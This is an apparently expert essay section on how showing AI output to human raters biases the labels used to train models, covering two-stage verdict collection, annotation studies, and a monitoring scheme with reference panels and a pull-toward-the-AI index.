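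Without such a group, one recent estimate is hard to interpret. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 tissue images, then repeat the task two weeks later with an AI's estimates on screen. The mean was 0.51 on a version of the measure that always lies between 0 and 1. In a regression, the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.44 and the expert's first estimate had a weight of 0.55. A ten-second countdown raised the AI's weight from 0.41 to 0.48, and experts with more years of practice relied on the AI less.

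These weights probably overstate the AI's influence. After two weeks, the experts' estimates would have changed somewhat even without help, and some would have moved closer to the AI's because both were estimating the same true percentage. The AI probably had some effect, since the experts' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when there was no countdown, though practice may have contributed. Following the AI also did some harm. One kind of DNA test requires at least 25 percent tumor cells, and experts who followed the AI across that threshold went from right to wrong 38 times and from wrong to right 29 times.

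Rosbach and colleagues cite earlier research in which people gave advice an average weight of about 0.3, and another medical study in which they gave an AI's advice on cancer risk a weight of 0.54. The weight of 0.5 in the example of the 25 raters is therefore plausible for numerical estimates, though toward the high end. No comparable figure exists for moral scores.

### Which verdict should train the model

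The developer should normally train on the first verdict, because the second includes the AI's error. If each rater gives the AI a weight of w, the average of n second verdicts has a variance of

(1 − w)²/n + 0.25w²

under the assumptions of the example, in which the AI's error variance is 0.25 and it makes the same error in all similar cases.

| Weight on the AI | Variance, 25 verdicts on one item | Variance, 10,000 similar cases |
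|---|---|---|
| 0 (first verdicts) | 0.04 | 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | 0.0367 | 0.0007 |
| 0.3 | 0.0421 | 0.0225 |
| 0.5 | 0.0725 | 0.0625 |

With 25 verdicts on one item, a small weight on the AI's answer helps, but in a large training dataset, a weight of only 0.05 makes the variance about seven times larger. The developer also loses nothing by keeping the first verdicts, because it can still add the AI's answer to them once, but it can't reliably remove that answer from second verdicts.

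Sometimes a rater realizes from the AI output that they misread the case, for instance by overlooking that the person asking for advice is 15. Their first verdict then doesn't apply to the actual case. A button marked "I misread the case" would let the developer discard that verdict and send the item to a new rater, whose first verdict would again be free of the AI's influence.

Second verdicts are still useful for decisions about a single item. They also show which of the AI's arguments change people's minds. A developer may want to check whether those arguments are sound before a chatbot repeats them to millions of users.

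### What happens without a first stage

Many annotation projects ask people to review a model's labels without first asking for their own. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested the effect with 410 annotators recruited through Prolific. Their main dataset was 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about health and vaccine decisions during the pandemic. Annotators chose which of 20 labels, such as "Mistrust or Skepticism", applied to each excerpt, and five people judged each one. One group worked alone. Others saw labels suggested by GPT-4, either as a list, as a list described as coming from AI, or already highlighted among the answer options. Another group saw suggestions from Llama, an open-weight model.

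The suggestions didn't save time. Annotators took an average of 54 seconds per excerpt without them and 66 to 91 seconds with them, although an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were may explain the difference. Annotators felt more confident with the suggestions and followed them closely. A majority of the five annotators chose 40 percent of GPT-4's suggested labels when they couldn't see the suggestions and 81 to 87 percent when they could, depending on the presentation. The share of suggested labels that all five chose rose from 8 percent to between 28 and 38 percent, so the labels would have looked much more reliable to anyone judging them by agreement.

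The suggestions also changed what a reader would conclude from the dataset. Annotators working alone applied the label "Basing decisions on data" to four excerpts. With a list of GPT-4's suggestions, they applied it to 19. That difference would give a health department quite a different idea of why people in these communities got vaccinated.

Schroeder and colleagues then used the labels to grade the models, as developers often do. They calculated F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines how many of a model's labels are correct with how many of the correct labels it finds. GPT-4 scored an average of 0.47 against the labels of people who had worked alone and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions. GPT-4's output was the same in both comparisons, so the increase came entirely from the change in people's labels. For "Health Education & Support", the score rose from 0.20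 to 0.76.

Attention checks would not have revealed the problem, because annotators who saw suggestions failed questions about their understanding of the task no more often than those who worked alone. Schroeder and colleagues did not test a two-stage procedure, in which annotators give their own label before seeing the model's, so their experiment measures the damage from showing the model's labels first but not how much of it the two-stage procedure would prevent.

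### Evidence on order

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared the two orders. Nineteen veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs, with help from an AI that flagged likely findings. Eleven saw the flags together with the image. The other eight recorded a diagnosis before seeing the flags and could then revise it.

Radiologists who saw the flags immediately reported 71 percent of the flagged findings, compared with 65 percent for those who answered first. They agreed more with each other (0.55 compared with 0.49, where 0 is chance agreement). On findings where experts usually agree, seeing the flags immediately made radiologists slightly more accurate when the AI was right (96 percent compared with 94) and less accurate when it was wrong (62 percent compared with 66). These differences are small, and with 19 participants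 some could be due to chance. The order mattered most for findings that weren't critical to the animal's health, perhaps because the radiologists examined the critical ones carefully whether or not the AI flagged them.

Those who answered first revised only 70 of their 10,560 answers, about 5 percent of the ones that differed from the AI's. Judging from the number of revisions and flags, they had reported roughly 61 percent of the flagged findings before seeing the flags. Seeing the flags therefore changed that rate by about four percentage points, while the other group's rate, 71 percent, was perhaps ten points above the unaided rate.

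This comparison between two small groups is rough, but a weight of advice measured in two stages may understate how much the same output influences people who see it from the start. In that case, a developer who used the weight to correct verdicts from raters who had consulted an assistant first would remove too little of the AI's influence.

A larger experiment suggests that a first verdict gives little protection when the rater knows almost nothing about the case. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, had 278 people rate four products, including a camera and a dog leash, on five-point scales. Everyone first rated each product after reading the seller's description. Half then read an AI summary of customer reviews, rated the product again, read four actual reviews and rated it a third time. The other half read the reviews before the summary. The researchers edited the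 summaries to be clearly positive or negative.

The AI summary moved people's opinion of a product by about 0.89 points when it came before the reviews and 0.39 points when it came after them. The reviews had about the same influence in either position. Everyone had rated the product before seeing the summary, but a rating based only on the seller's description was easy to move. People resisted the summary better once they had read the reviews behind it. Raters should therefore see everything relevant to a moral case before giving their first verdict. For a family quarrel, that includes whatever each side has said.

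Participants also often misjudged what had influenced them. In about 28 percent of cases, they ranked the reviews as more helpful even though the AI summary had changed their rating more. They made the opposite mistake in about 5 percent. So asking raters afterward whether the AI affected their verdict can't replace recording a verdict beforehand.

Seeing advice first can push people away from it as well as toward it. In five studies reported in *Pushing away from representative advice* (Rader, Soll and Larrick, 2015), people who received advice before forming an opinion adjusted away from it, and gave fewer estimates close to it than people who answered first and then revised. According to the Association for Psychological Science's summary of this research, *Some Advice on Advice*, those who answered first were more accurate and less influenced by bad advice, but both groups did better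 than people with no advice.

Whether people move away from a suggestion may depend on the form of the answer. Someone who starts from a suggested number can adjust it slightly, whereas the annotators and radiologists could only accept or reject each label. But the order changed the answers in all of these studies, so a developer that mixes the two orders in one dataset combines two different kinds of verdict.

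### A project that hid the model's labels

Some annotation teams already ask for a judgment before showing model output. For *WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026), the language-learning company Duolingo had annotators decide what short sentences in 11 languages reveal about their speakers, such as whether the speaker is an adult, a parent or a vegetarian. The team revealed model outputs only after annotators had made their first judgments, citing the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues as a reason.

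Model output could still influence the labels. Before annotation began, the team used GPT-4o to find patterns in earlier labels, and experts turned some of these patterns into the new guidelines that every annotator followed. A senior expert also reviewed some of the cases where the annotator and a model disagreed, and could change the label.

The new guidelines changed some labels greatly. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement, the old and new labels for a speaker's gender scored above 0.9 in Japanese and Italian but below 0.1 in English and Chinese. The sample was deliberately weighted toward sentences where a model's labels differed from the old ones, which exaggerates the change. Experts reviewed everything the model suggested, so the new rules may well be better. But if a model helps write the instructions for a moral rating task, its suggestions about what matters can reach every rater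 before the first verdict.

The project can't show how much independence hiding the labels preserved, because it had no comparison group that saw the labels first. Also, only one annotator labeled the sentences in each language, so nobody could calculate how much annotators' errors overlapped.

### When raters compare a model's answers

In RLHF, raters have to read model output because they are comparing it. If a nurse asks a chatbot whether to report a friend who came to work drunk, and both replies advise her to report him, raters will read that advice before they judge the replies. The developer can still withhold everything except the question and the two replies, including an AI judge's opinion of which reply is better, its critique, the reward model's scores, other raters' choices and the names of the models. If raters read the critique before choosing, the developer also can't use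 their choices to test the judge, because the critique may have influenced those choices, just as GPT-4's suggestions influenced the labels it scored so well against.

Asking for the verdict first probably matters most when the replies are close in quality. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested models only on comparisons that a rater had marked "much better", because raters were less consistent when they repeated comparisons they had marked "slightly better". A model's critique would presumably change many of those weak preferences.

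The developer can also ask for the rater's own view of the dilemma before showing the two replies. The rater sees only the nurse's message, chooses what the nurse should do from options such as reporting him, talking to him first, or "not sure", and gives a confidence rating. The page then locks the answer and shows the replies in random order. The rater picks the better one and answers again what the nurse should do.

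The first answer gives the rater's verdict on the dilemma before either reply could influence it, and the developer can compare such verdicts with the finished chatbot's advice. The difference between the first and last answers measures how far the replies moved the rater, though this again requires a control group. The rater still states a preference after reading model output, and that preference doesn't have to match the rater's own view. Someone who would talk to the friend first might still prefer a reply that argues for reporting him because it explains the danger to patients better.

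If both replies recommend the same thing, they may influence the rater more than either would alone. Tsuchiya and Baba varied how many AIs gave advice and how much they agreed. People relied too much on the advice when the AIs strongly agreed, while a single dissenting AI reduced the pressure to conform. Their tasks had right answers, and the AIs were simple prediction models with explanations written by GPT-4o. Still, it seems wise for developers to pair replies that recommend different things when they can, so that at least one includes considerations the other leaves out.

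Asking for the rater's view first could also distort the comparison. A rater who has just said that the nurse should talk to her friend may favor whichever reply agrees, even if it is badly reasoned. The reward model would then learn more about which opinions are common and less about what makes a good reply. Asking the opening question in a random half of comparisons would measure this effect. With 2,000 comparisons in each half, a difference of about three percentage points in how often raters choose one type of reply would just reach statistical significance.

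### Extra time and stubborn raters

The extra time depends on the task. In the X-ray experiment, radiologists who answered first took about as long as the others, averaging 191 and 189 seconds per image respectively. But they were already spending minutes on each image, and they rarely revised anything. A second verdict adds proportionally more time to a shorter task. If a comparison takes 40 seconds and the second stage adds 20, using it on every item would increase rating time by half. Using it on a random tenth of items would increase rating time by 5 percent and still show how much the AI output changes people's verdicts.

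Longer tasks can also change who finishes. In the Behavioural Insights Team's *How can LLMs reduce our own biases* (2025), waiting for a chatbot's replies made some versions of an online experiment longer, and dropout rates differed between versions. If the same happened in a rating task, the longer version would lose the raters with the least patience or time.

Another way to save time is to show the AI's answer only when it differs from the first verdict, as *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) did in an image task. In the comparison of moral verdicts described earlier, leading models disagreed with the human majority on about 11 percent of cases, so few raters would need a second screen. But raters paid by the item would soon notice that agreeing with the AI gets them to the next item faster, and might start guessing its answer. Choosing at random which items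 get a second screen avoids that incentive.

Raters who have committed to an answer tend to defend it. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites several studies in which people discounted advice more when it was further from their first judgment, though it also cites one in which clinicians moved toward an algorithm's estimate even when they strongly disagreed at first. Stubbornness is a problem for a hospital that wants the best diagnosis from a doctor and an AI together, but much less of a problem for a developer if only first verdicts go into training.

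### Careless first answers

Raters who expect help may put less effort into the first verdict, though the evidence for this is indirect. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports an experiment in which 61 percent of people with an AI assistant used it mainly to get answers. When they later had to work alone, they solved fewer problems and skipped more than they had on a test beforehand. They chose how to use the assistant, so something else about them may explain part of the decline, although they had started out about as skilled as the others.

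Careless clicks do less damage than shared AI errors, but they still pull the results of yes-or-no questions toward 50 percent. Suppose 70 percent of raters would approve of an act if they thought about it, and 30 percent of first verdicts are random clicks. The measured approval rate would be 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 50 = 64 percent. The random clicks make the majority look smaller without reversing it, whereas shared AI advice can reverse it.

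Telling raters that their first verdict is the one that counts may help, especially if most items have no second stage. Bonuses may not help, since a bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants in *Bias in the Loop* had no consistent effect on performance. A developer can check for carelessness by repeating a few items later in the session and comparing the first verdicts with those of raters who never see AI output.

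### Raters who have already consulted an AI

A rater can still ask a chatbot about the case before locking in a verdict. The measured weight of advice won't reveal this and may even look reassuringly low. If the rater privately consulted the same model that the tool uses, the first verdict probably already matches the AI's answer, so the rater has no reason to change it. A pool of people who copied the AI would then seem as resistant to its influence as a pool of confident, independent thinkers. Comparing how often first verdicts match the AI's answer in the main pool and in a supervised reference panel would help distinguish the two.

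A little private AI use by raters is tolerable, because the error their verdicts share is proportional to the square of the fraction of verdicts made with AI help. But asking for a verdict before showing model output can't replace restrictions on AI use, and asking for a written reason may encourage raters to break those restrictions.

*The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports that people overestimate how much time and effort AI saves on simple tasks. Participants who did their first two tasks with AI used it in 44.5 percent of later tasks, more often than those who started without it. Raters should do their training items without AI so that they don't get into the habit of using it.

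Seeing the AI's answer in the second stage can influence a rater's first verdicts on later items. A rater who has seen an AI's answers to 50 moral cases has learned how it tends to reason, and may apply that reasoning to the next case before its answer appears. In the GPT-4o experiments described earlier, most of the shift in people's moral leanings remained after two weeks, so a short break between items wouldn't solve the problem. *An Experimental Study of AI Decision Support and Human Judgment* (AEA RCT Registry, 2026) describes a trial on how earlier exposure to AI advice affects later judgments. The trial finished on November 2, 2026, and its target was at least 200 managers, each working through three cases.

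A developer can reduce this influence by collecting all of a session's first verdicts before showing any AI output, although raters will then have to reread the cases. It can also never show AI output to some raters and compare their first verdicts with everyone else's. If the two groups' first verdicts start out similar and drift apart over several weeks, seeing AI output on earlier items is probably affecting raters' first verdicts on later ones.

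## Monitoring the pool's diversity over time

Raters may absorb a chatbot's way of judging over months, and a supplier may gradually replace them with people who use AI more. To notice such changes, a developer has to measure the pool repeatedly and in the same way each time. Growing agreement among raters is the most obvious sign, but it has harmless causes too.

### Why rising agreement is ambiguous

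Suppose two randomly chosen raters gave the same verdict on 75 percent of cases in January and 85 percent in July. The table lists possible causes of the increase and the pattern each would tend to produce.

| Cause | Expected pattern |
|---|---|
| Clearer guidelines | A jump when the new guidelines arrive, mostly on the cases they cover |
| Better training or more practice | Raters who judge the same case twice contradict themselves less |
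| Turnover | Raters who stayed throughout agree with each other no more than before |
| Moral learning | Raters change their minds gradually and stand by the change on reflection |
| Shared AI influence | Verdicts move toward the AI's on cases where it differs from people who rated without it |

The patterns overlap, since a rater whom a chatbot has persuaded may also stand by the change on reflection.

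In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of practice on annotators. Twenty-five people, ten of them psychologists or communication experts, identified manipulation techniques in dialogues about teenagers. Each person labeled 30 dialogues, then about 175 others, then the same 30 again. On a scale where 0 is chance, agreement among the experts rose from 0.383 to 0.405, while agreement among the others hardly changed. Models trained on the second set of labels scored slightly higher than models trained on the first.

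Markiewicz and colleagues take this as a sign that the annotators, especially the experts, became more competent. But they tested the models on dialogues that the same people had labeled in between, so the higher scores may only mean that the annotators had settled into habits. Agreement and model scores could have risen in the same way if everyone had started consulting the same chatbot.

Falling agreement is hard to interpret too. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three students labeled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language. Their agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh, although it was 0.76 across the whole dataset, which is excellent by the usual convention. Agreement was 0.98 on tweets that all three labeled within a minute of each other and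 0.65 on tweets they labeled more than a day apart.

Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people who work at the same time have similar energy and a similar view of borderline cases. But agreement had already fallen to 0.80 for tweets labeled between one minute and an hour apart, and energy rarely changes that quickly. The students couldn't see each other's labels, but they may have talked. If they did, the near-perfect agreement was the problem, and the later labels were more independent.

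Movement toward an AI's ratings can be an improvement. In the political science tasks described earlier, Nakamura and colleagues found that crowd workers' agreement with the three doctoral students averaged 0.199, while the LLMs' averaged 0.329. Crowd workers who became more careful would probably have moved closer to both the students and the LLMs. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) reports that GPT-5's ratings followed the average of a group of participants more closely than 29 of the 36 participants' ratings did. A developer therefore needs to know how careful people would rate items without AI before it can treat movement toward the AI's ratings as a sign of influence.

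### What the usual measures miss

Krippendorff's alpha compares how often raters disagree with how often they would disagree by chance:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. Suppose half of all verdicts are "permissible" and two raters disagree on 30 percent of cases. By chance they would disagree on 50 percent, so alpha is 1 − 0.3/0.5 = 0.4. If the developer then switches to easier cases, where 90 percent of verdicts are "permissible", raters might disagree on only 15 percent of cases. But chance disagreement is now 18 percent, so alpha falls to 0.17. Alpha can therefore change just because the cases did. Alpha also doesn't reflect changes that move all raters equally, so it stays the same if everyone scores every case one point higher.

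Entropy measures how divided raters are on one item. If p is the share of raters who choose an answer, the entropy is −Σ p log₂ p, summed over all the answers. For a yes-or-no question, it is 1 when raters split evenly, 0.47 when they split 90 to 10, and 0 when they all agree. Entropy doesn't show which answer the majority chose, so it stays at 0.72 when a pool goes from 80 percent approval to 80 percent disapproval. It also depends on the number of raters. If the public is evenly divided, the average entropy is about 0.83 with five raters per item and 0.97 with 25, so a developer that adds raters to each item will seem to have a more diverse pool.

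Error correlation is the most relevant measure because it determines the effective number of raters. Calculating it requires a right answer, and for moral questions the nearest substitute is the average verdict of people who rated without AI. The measure has two problems. First, correlation subtracts each rater's average error, so it misses any influence that makes everyone stricter by the same amount on every case. Second, the substitute is itself slightly wrong, and because that error enters every rater's result, it makes independent raters look correlated. If each rater's error has a variance of 1 and the comparison group has 20 members, two independent raters will show a correlation of about 0.05. The formula for the effective number would then give at most 21 for an independent pool of any size.

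### Building a monitor

A developer that wants to tell the causes apart needs several kinds of data on the same items:

1. It sets aside a few hundred moral cases that it never publishes or uses for training. This is the reserve.
2. It recruits a reference panel of perhaps 20 people, who rate the reserve without AI under controlled conditions such as a supervised room.
3. It collects verdicts on the same cases from the chatbots that raters use most, several times each, and stores them with the date, model version and prompt.
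4. Every two or three months, it mixes reserve cases into the pool's ordinary work without marking them.
5. It records when each rater joined and left, which supplier they came from, how much they use AI, and when the guidelines changed.

Using AI at home can also affect verdicts, so some panel members should be people who rarely or never use it. The panel should resemble the pool in age, education and country, or the developer will mistake the effects of differences in these traits for the effect of AI.

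School testing has long used repeated items. NAEP, the national assessment of American students, gives scorers answers from earlier years to qualify the scorers and to check that their standards match the earlier ones. NCES, the federal agency responsible for NAEP, has 5 to 25 percent of written answers scored twice. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) describes a study that repeated moral questions. In ten sessions over two weeks, the same people decided which of two patients should get a kidney.

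Raters who recognize a case may just repeat their old answer. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, reduced this risk in a larger kidney study by changing the order of the patients' characteristics, and which patient appeared on the left, each time they repeated a case.

Each round should last several days so that one unusual day has less effect on the results. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) divides labeling error into item difficulty, the annotator's stable tendencies, and noise that varies from session to session. Raters can share that noise, for instance if a shocking news story makes everyone harsher for a day. The reserve cases should appear at random points in a session, because raters can also change as they work. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) reports that the accuracy of some crowd workers changed considerably while they labeled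 200 images.

How often to run a round depends on how fast the pool changes. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, derive a rule for companies that pay people to evaluate an AI product. When each evaluation is precise, the best interval between evaluations is proportional to the square root of the cost of an evaluation and inversely proportional to the square root of the drift rate, which is the variance that unexplained changes add each week. If this variance is four times as large, rounds should therefore be twice as frequent.

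### An index of pull toward the AI

A simple index shows whether the pool's ratings differ from the panel's in the direction of the model's. For each case, the developer subtracts the panel's average from the model's verdict and then from the pool's average. The index is the slope from regressing the second difference on the first across cases. The numbers below are illustrative, with wrongness scored from 0 to 10.

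| Case | Panel | Model | Pool | Model − panel | Pool − panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a teenager's diary | 5.0 | 7.0 | 5.6 | +2.0 | +0.6 |
| Keeping extra change from a cashier | 5.5 | 6.5 | 5.7 | +1.0 | +0.2 |
| Leaving a party without a goodbye | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 0 | +0.1 |
| Pretending to like a gift | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.6 | −1.0 | −0.4 |
| Skipping a sister's wedding | 6.0 | 4.0 | 5.5 | −2.0 | −0.5 |

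Both columns of differences average zero, so the slope is the sum of their row-by-row products divided by the sum of the squared model differences, or 2.8/10 = 0.28. On average, the pool's verdicts are 28 percent of the way from the panel's to the model's. If the columns didn't average zero, the developer would first subtract each column's average from its entries. This removes any general difference in strictness between pool and panel, even one caused by AI, so the developer should track the average difference separately.

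Noise in the panel's average inflates the slope. If the panel scores the diary case half a point too low, both differences for that case rise by half a point, as if the pool had followed the model. Suppose the true model differences have a variance of 2, as in the table, and a single person's score has a variance of 4. The average of a 20-person panel then has an error variance of 0.2, and a pool with no AI influence would have an index of about 0.2/2.2 = 0.09. With a panel of eight, the index would be 0.2.

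To remove this inflation, the developer can split the panel at random into halves A and B, then compare the pool with A and the model with B. The two differences no longer share an error, so the index for an uninfluenced pool averages zero. Noise in half B still makes real influence look slightly too small, turning 0.28 into about 0.23 if each half has ten members. A small change to the formula corrects this too:

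index = cov(pool − A, model − B) / cov(model − A, model − B)

Here cov is the covariance across cases. The developer can then swap the halves and average the results. This procedure doesn't remove errors that the whole panel shares, so panel members shouldn't discuss the cases with each other.

The index can also rise because the model's verdicts have become more like the pool's. This is likely if the developer trains the model on the pool's verdicts. The developer should therefore calculate the index twice, once with the current model's verdicts and once with the model verdicts stored in the first round. If the developer also keeps the panel's verdicts fixed, the second index can change only if the pool's verdicts change.

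*Do Reviewers Still Reward Lexical Complexity?* (Zheng, 2026) similarly used a fixed model to study human reviewers at ICLR, a machine learning conference. One model family had reviewed papers from 2018 to 2025 within three months, using the same prompt, so its standards couldn't have changed from one year's papers to the next. The link between elaborate vocabulary and higher scores fell from 0.142 to −0.015 for human reviewers but stayed at about 0.08 for the model. Zheng concludes that the reviewers had changed, not just the papers.

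The human and model scores had a correlation of 0.245, close to the usual agreement between two human reviewers, so measuring overall agreement would not have revealed this difference. Zheng's method could help a developer interpret ordinary ratings, where the cases change every month. It requires a fixed model, such as an open-weight model run on the developer's own computers, which also keeps the reserve cases private. A commercial chatbot is unsuitable because its maker can update it without notice.

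### Separating drift from turnover

A pool's average can change because raters change their minds or because different people are rating. Zhang and Esposito studied an AI system that conducts job interviews. Three reviewers scored its interviews from March to August 2026, and one who joined in May scored the same batches 0.79 standard deviations lower than a colleague did. From May 9 to August 10, the system's improvement raised the average score by 0.48 standard deviations, but the new reviewer's severity lowered it by 0.34, so it rose by only 0.13 (figures are rounded).

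Zhang and Esposito compared reviewers within each batch to find out how the system had changed. A developer monitoring raters instead keeps the cases fixed to find out how the raters have changed. The pool's index is the weighted average of its members' indices, so the developer can calculate it separately for people who stayed, left and joined. In this illustration, 40 of 100 raters leave between January and July, and 40 others replace them.

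| Group | Share of pool | January | July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed | 60% | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Left | 40% | 0.07 | |
| Joined | 40% | | 0.27 |
| Whole pool | | 0.10 | 0.21 |

The index rose by 0.11. Change within raters contributed 0.6 × (0.17 − 0.12) = 0.03, and turnover contributed 0.4 × (0.27 − 0.07) = 0.08. Because turnover contributed more, the developer should look first at where the new raters came from. If some raters judge many more cases than others, each rater should be weighted by the number of verdicts they give, because a change in who judges most of the cases affects the training data just as turnover does.

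The split may also differ between types of question. The strict reviewer in Zhang and Esposito's study scored delays in the conversation 1.40 standard deviations lower than the colleague did, but scored its structure only 0.13 lower. Raters could likewise follow a chatbot on privacy questions and ignore it on family questions.

### Sample size and false alarms

The five cases in the illustration are far too few for monitoring in practice. With 20 pool raters and 20 panel members per case, and the variances assumed above, the index of an uninfluenced pool would fall between −0.44 and 0.44 in 95 percent of rounds. The range shrinks to ±0.10 with 100 cases and ±0.05 with 400. The developer would need about 100 cases to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise of 0.13 between two rounds, and about 400 to have the same chance of detecting a rise of 0.07. Rating 400 cases requires 8,000 verdicts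 from the pool, which would take about 90 hours at 40 seconds each. Real differences between pool and panel on particular cases would make the index less precise.

Even with 400 cases, this monitor can't rule out harmful influence, because influence too small for it to detect can still do damage in a large training dataset.

People also change moral verdicts for no apparent reason. In the study by Keswani and colleagues, 404 people completed at least three sessions, and on average they changed their answer to a repeated case between 6 and 20 percent of the time, more often when the choice was difficult. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a stylistic habit in research papers, two annotators gave the same label as before on 61 and 67 of 80 hidden repeats. Preferences between chatbot answers can be even less stable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*,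 participants favored the same answer three days later in only 17 of the 29 comparisons where they had first marked one answer "slightly better". An alarm set to go off whenever a tenth of verdicts changed would therefore go off in many ordinary rounds.

The direction of the changes is more informative. Ordinary noise should move about as many yes-or-no verdicts toward the model's answer as away from it. If 200 verdicts change independently, 115 or more would move toward the model by chance only about 2 percent of the time. Changes by the same rater or on the same case are not independent, so the threshold has to be higher in practice.

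This comparison works only if the developer chooses repeated items without regard to the first verdicts. Suppose a rater approves of 200 acts out of 1,000. The rater then judges them all again and changes 60 approvals to disapprovals and 60 disapprovals to approvals, so the total stays at 200. If the developer instead repeats 100 approved and 100 disapproved acts, it should expect about 30 changes to disapproval and seven or eight to approval. The approval rate would fall from 50 to 39 percent, even though the rater's standards hadn't changed.

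Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, simulated this problem for the testing organization ETS, with 50 to 1,000 rescored answers. When the sample had equal numbers of answers at each score, the usual statistical test produced far too many false alarms. They corrected this by comparing the new scores with a second set of scores from the first occasion, separately for each original score. This lowered the false alarm rate to about 2 percent. Their best measure detected 79 percent of real changes on average, but fewer in small samples. A developer can do the same if two sets of raters judge the reserve in the first round.

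Frequent testing produces more false alarms. With a 5 percent false alarm rate, a monthly test has a 46 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Lowering the rate to 1 percent reduces that chance to 11 percent. Before acting on a first alarm, the developer could also repeat the test on cases that the pool hasn't seen.

Too little change in a rater's answers to repeated cases can also be a warning. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, compared how an expert reader and LLMs divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labeled each segment's function. When the reader repeated the task months later, the boundaries were much the same but many labels had changed. Shvets proposes that if supposedly human labels are as stable as the boundaries, we should suspect that a model produced them. A study of one reader can't establish a normal rate of change, and raters with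 firm moral views may be consistent without using a model. But if a pool suddenly became much more consistent on repeated cases, that would be worth investigating.

### After an alarm

Before running the first round, the developer should decide what it could do about a bad result. Zhang and Esposito show that an evaluation is useless if its result can't change what a company does next.

After an alarm, the developer should first check whether something distorted the measurement, such as a new model version, a change in the guidelines or a problem with the panel. If the result holds up on new cases, the developer should find out which raters and question types account for it. A random sample of perhaps 50 raters can then judge new reserve cases under supervision, as described earlier for low scorers. If the pull disappears under supervision, the developer can tighten its restrictions on AI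 use during work. If it remains, stricter rules probably won't help. Meanwhile, the developer can leave the affected question types out of training, starting with the verdicts collected since the last normal round.

Test scoring has more direct remedies, but they fit moral questions poorly. NCIEA's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* describes mixing answers that experts have already scored into scorers' ordinary work. Scorers who disagree with the experts too often may be retrained or dismissed, or have their work rescored. Moral cases have no such expert scores. If the developer retrained raters until they matched the panel, it would replace the AI's influence with the panel's.

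### When the standard of comparison changes

Reserve cases can leak when raters paste them into chatbots or discuss them on a forum, and an AI company may then train on them. According to *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), exposure changes what test scores mean, which is why secure testing programs publish their methods but not their questions. A developer can check for leaks by adding new cases to every round. If the pool has moved toward the model on old reserve cases but not on similar new ones, raters have probably already seen the old cases or a chatbot's answers to them.

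The index can also fall because the panel's judgments have become more like the AI's. If the pool gives the AI a weight of w₁ and the panel gives it a weight of w₂, the index measures (w₁ − w₂)/(1 − w₂). With a pool weight of 0.3, the index is 0.3 when the panel is free of AI influence, 0.22 when the panel's weight is 0.1, and zero when the two weights are equal. Comparing the panel's new verdicts with its stored ones would show that they had changed, but not whether the cause was the AI or a real shift in public morality.

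Keeping the same people on the panel is difficult too. In the study by Keswani and colleagues, only 132 of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks completed all five sessions, even though the study lasted about two weeks. New members should serve alongside old ones for at least one round before the old ones leave, so that the developer can measure how their verdicts differ.

Panel members who don't use AI will become harder to replace. At the rate in the American surveys described earlier, about nine members of a panel of 20 non-users will still be non-users after five years. At some point, nobody suitable will be free of AI influence. A panel that works without AI can still show the effect of using AI during the task, but not the effect of the AI influence its members have absorbed elsewhere.

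Moral verdicts collected before chatbots became common could then serve as the baseline. But models have probably trained on the public ones, and people may have changed their views for good reasons. The ICLR reviewers apparently stopped rewarding elaborate vocabulary once people could produce it without effort using an LLM, while the fixed model kept rewarding it. Old verdicts are useful for measuring change, but a developer that treated them as the right answers would count every moral improvement since then as an error.

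### Why disagreement should not earn a bonus

If a developer worried about convergence paid suppliers more for pools with more disagreement, suppliers could earn the bonus most easily through careless work. Suppose 80 percent of raters approve of an act, which gives an entropy of 0.72 bits. If 40 percent of the raters started clicking at random, approval would fall to 68 percent and entropy would rise to 0.90 bits, increasing the supplier's pay even though the data had become worse.

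Raters could also earn the bonus by asking a chatbot for its verdict and giving the opposite. If half the pool did this while the rest thought for themselves, disagreement would often rise, but half the verdicts would depend entirely on the AI. Even honest raters would have a reason to exaggerate their differences. When nearly everyone would agree after careful thought, such as on whether a chatbot should help someone poison a neighbor's dog, disagreement mostly comes from people who misread the question.

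The developer should therefore not base raters' or suppliers' pay on the monitor's results. It can instead pay suppliers for work that doesn't influence raters' verdicts, such as recruiting people who use AI less, recording who they are, and giving them enough time to read each case.

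## When AI-assisted raters are worth having

Most of the measures described so far keep AI away from raters or look for signs of its influence. These measures have a serious drawback on long or technical items, because people working alone overlook errors that an AI would point out. If a rater independently approves a program with a security hole, training on that verdict still rewards insecure code. Hiring more raters doesn't help if most of them overlook the same hole.

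### Errors that people miss

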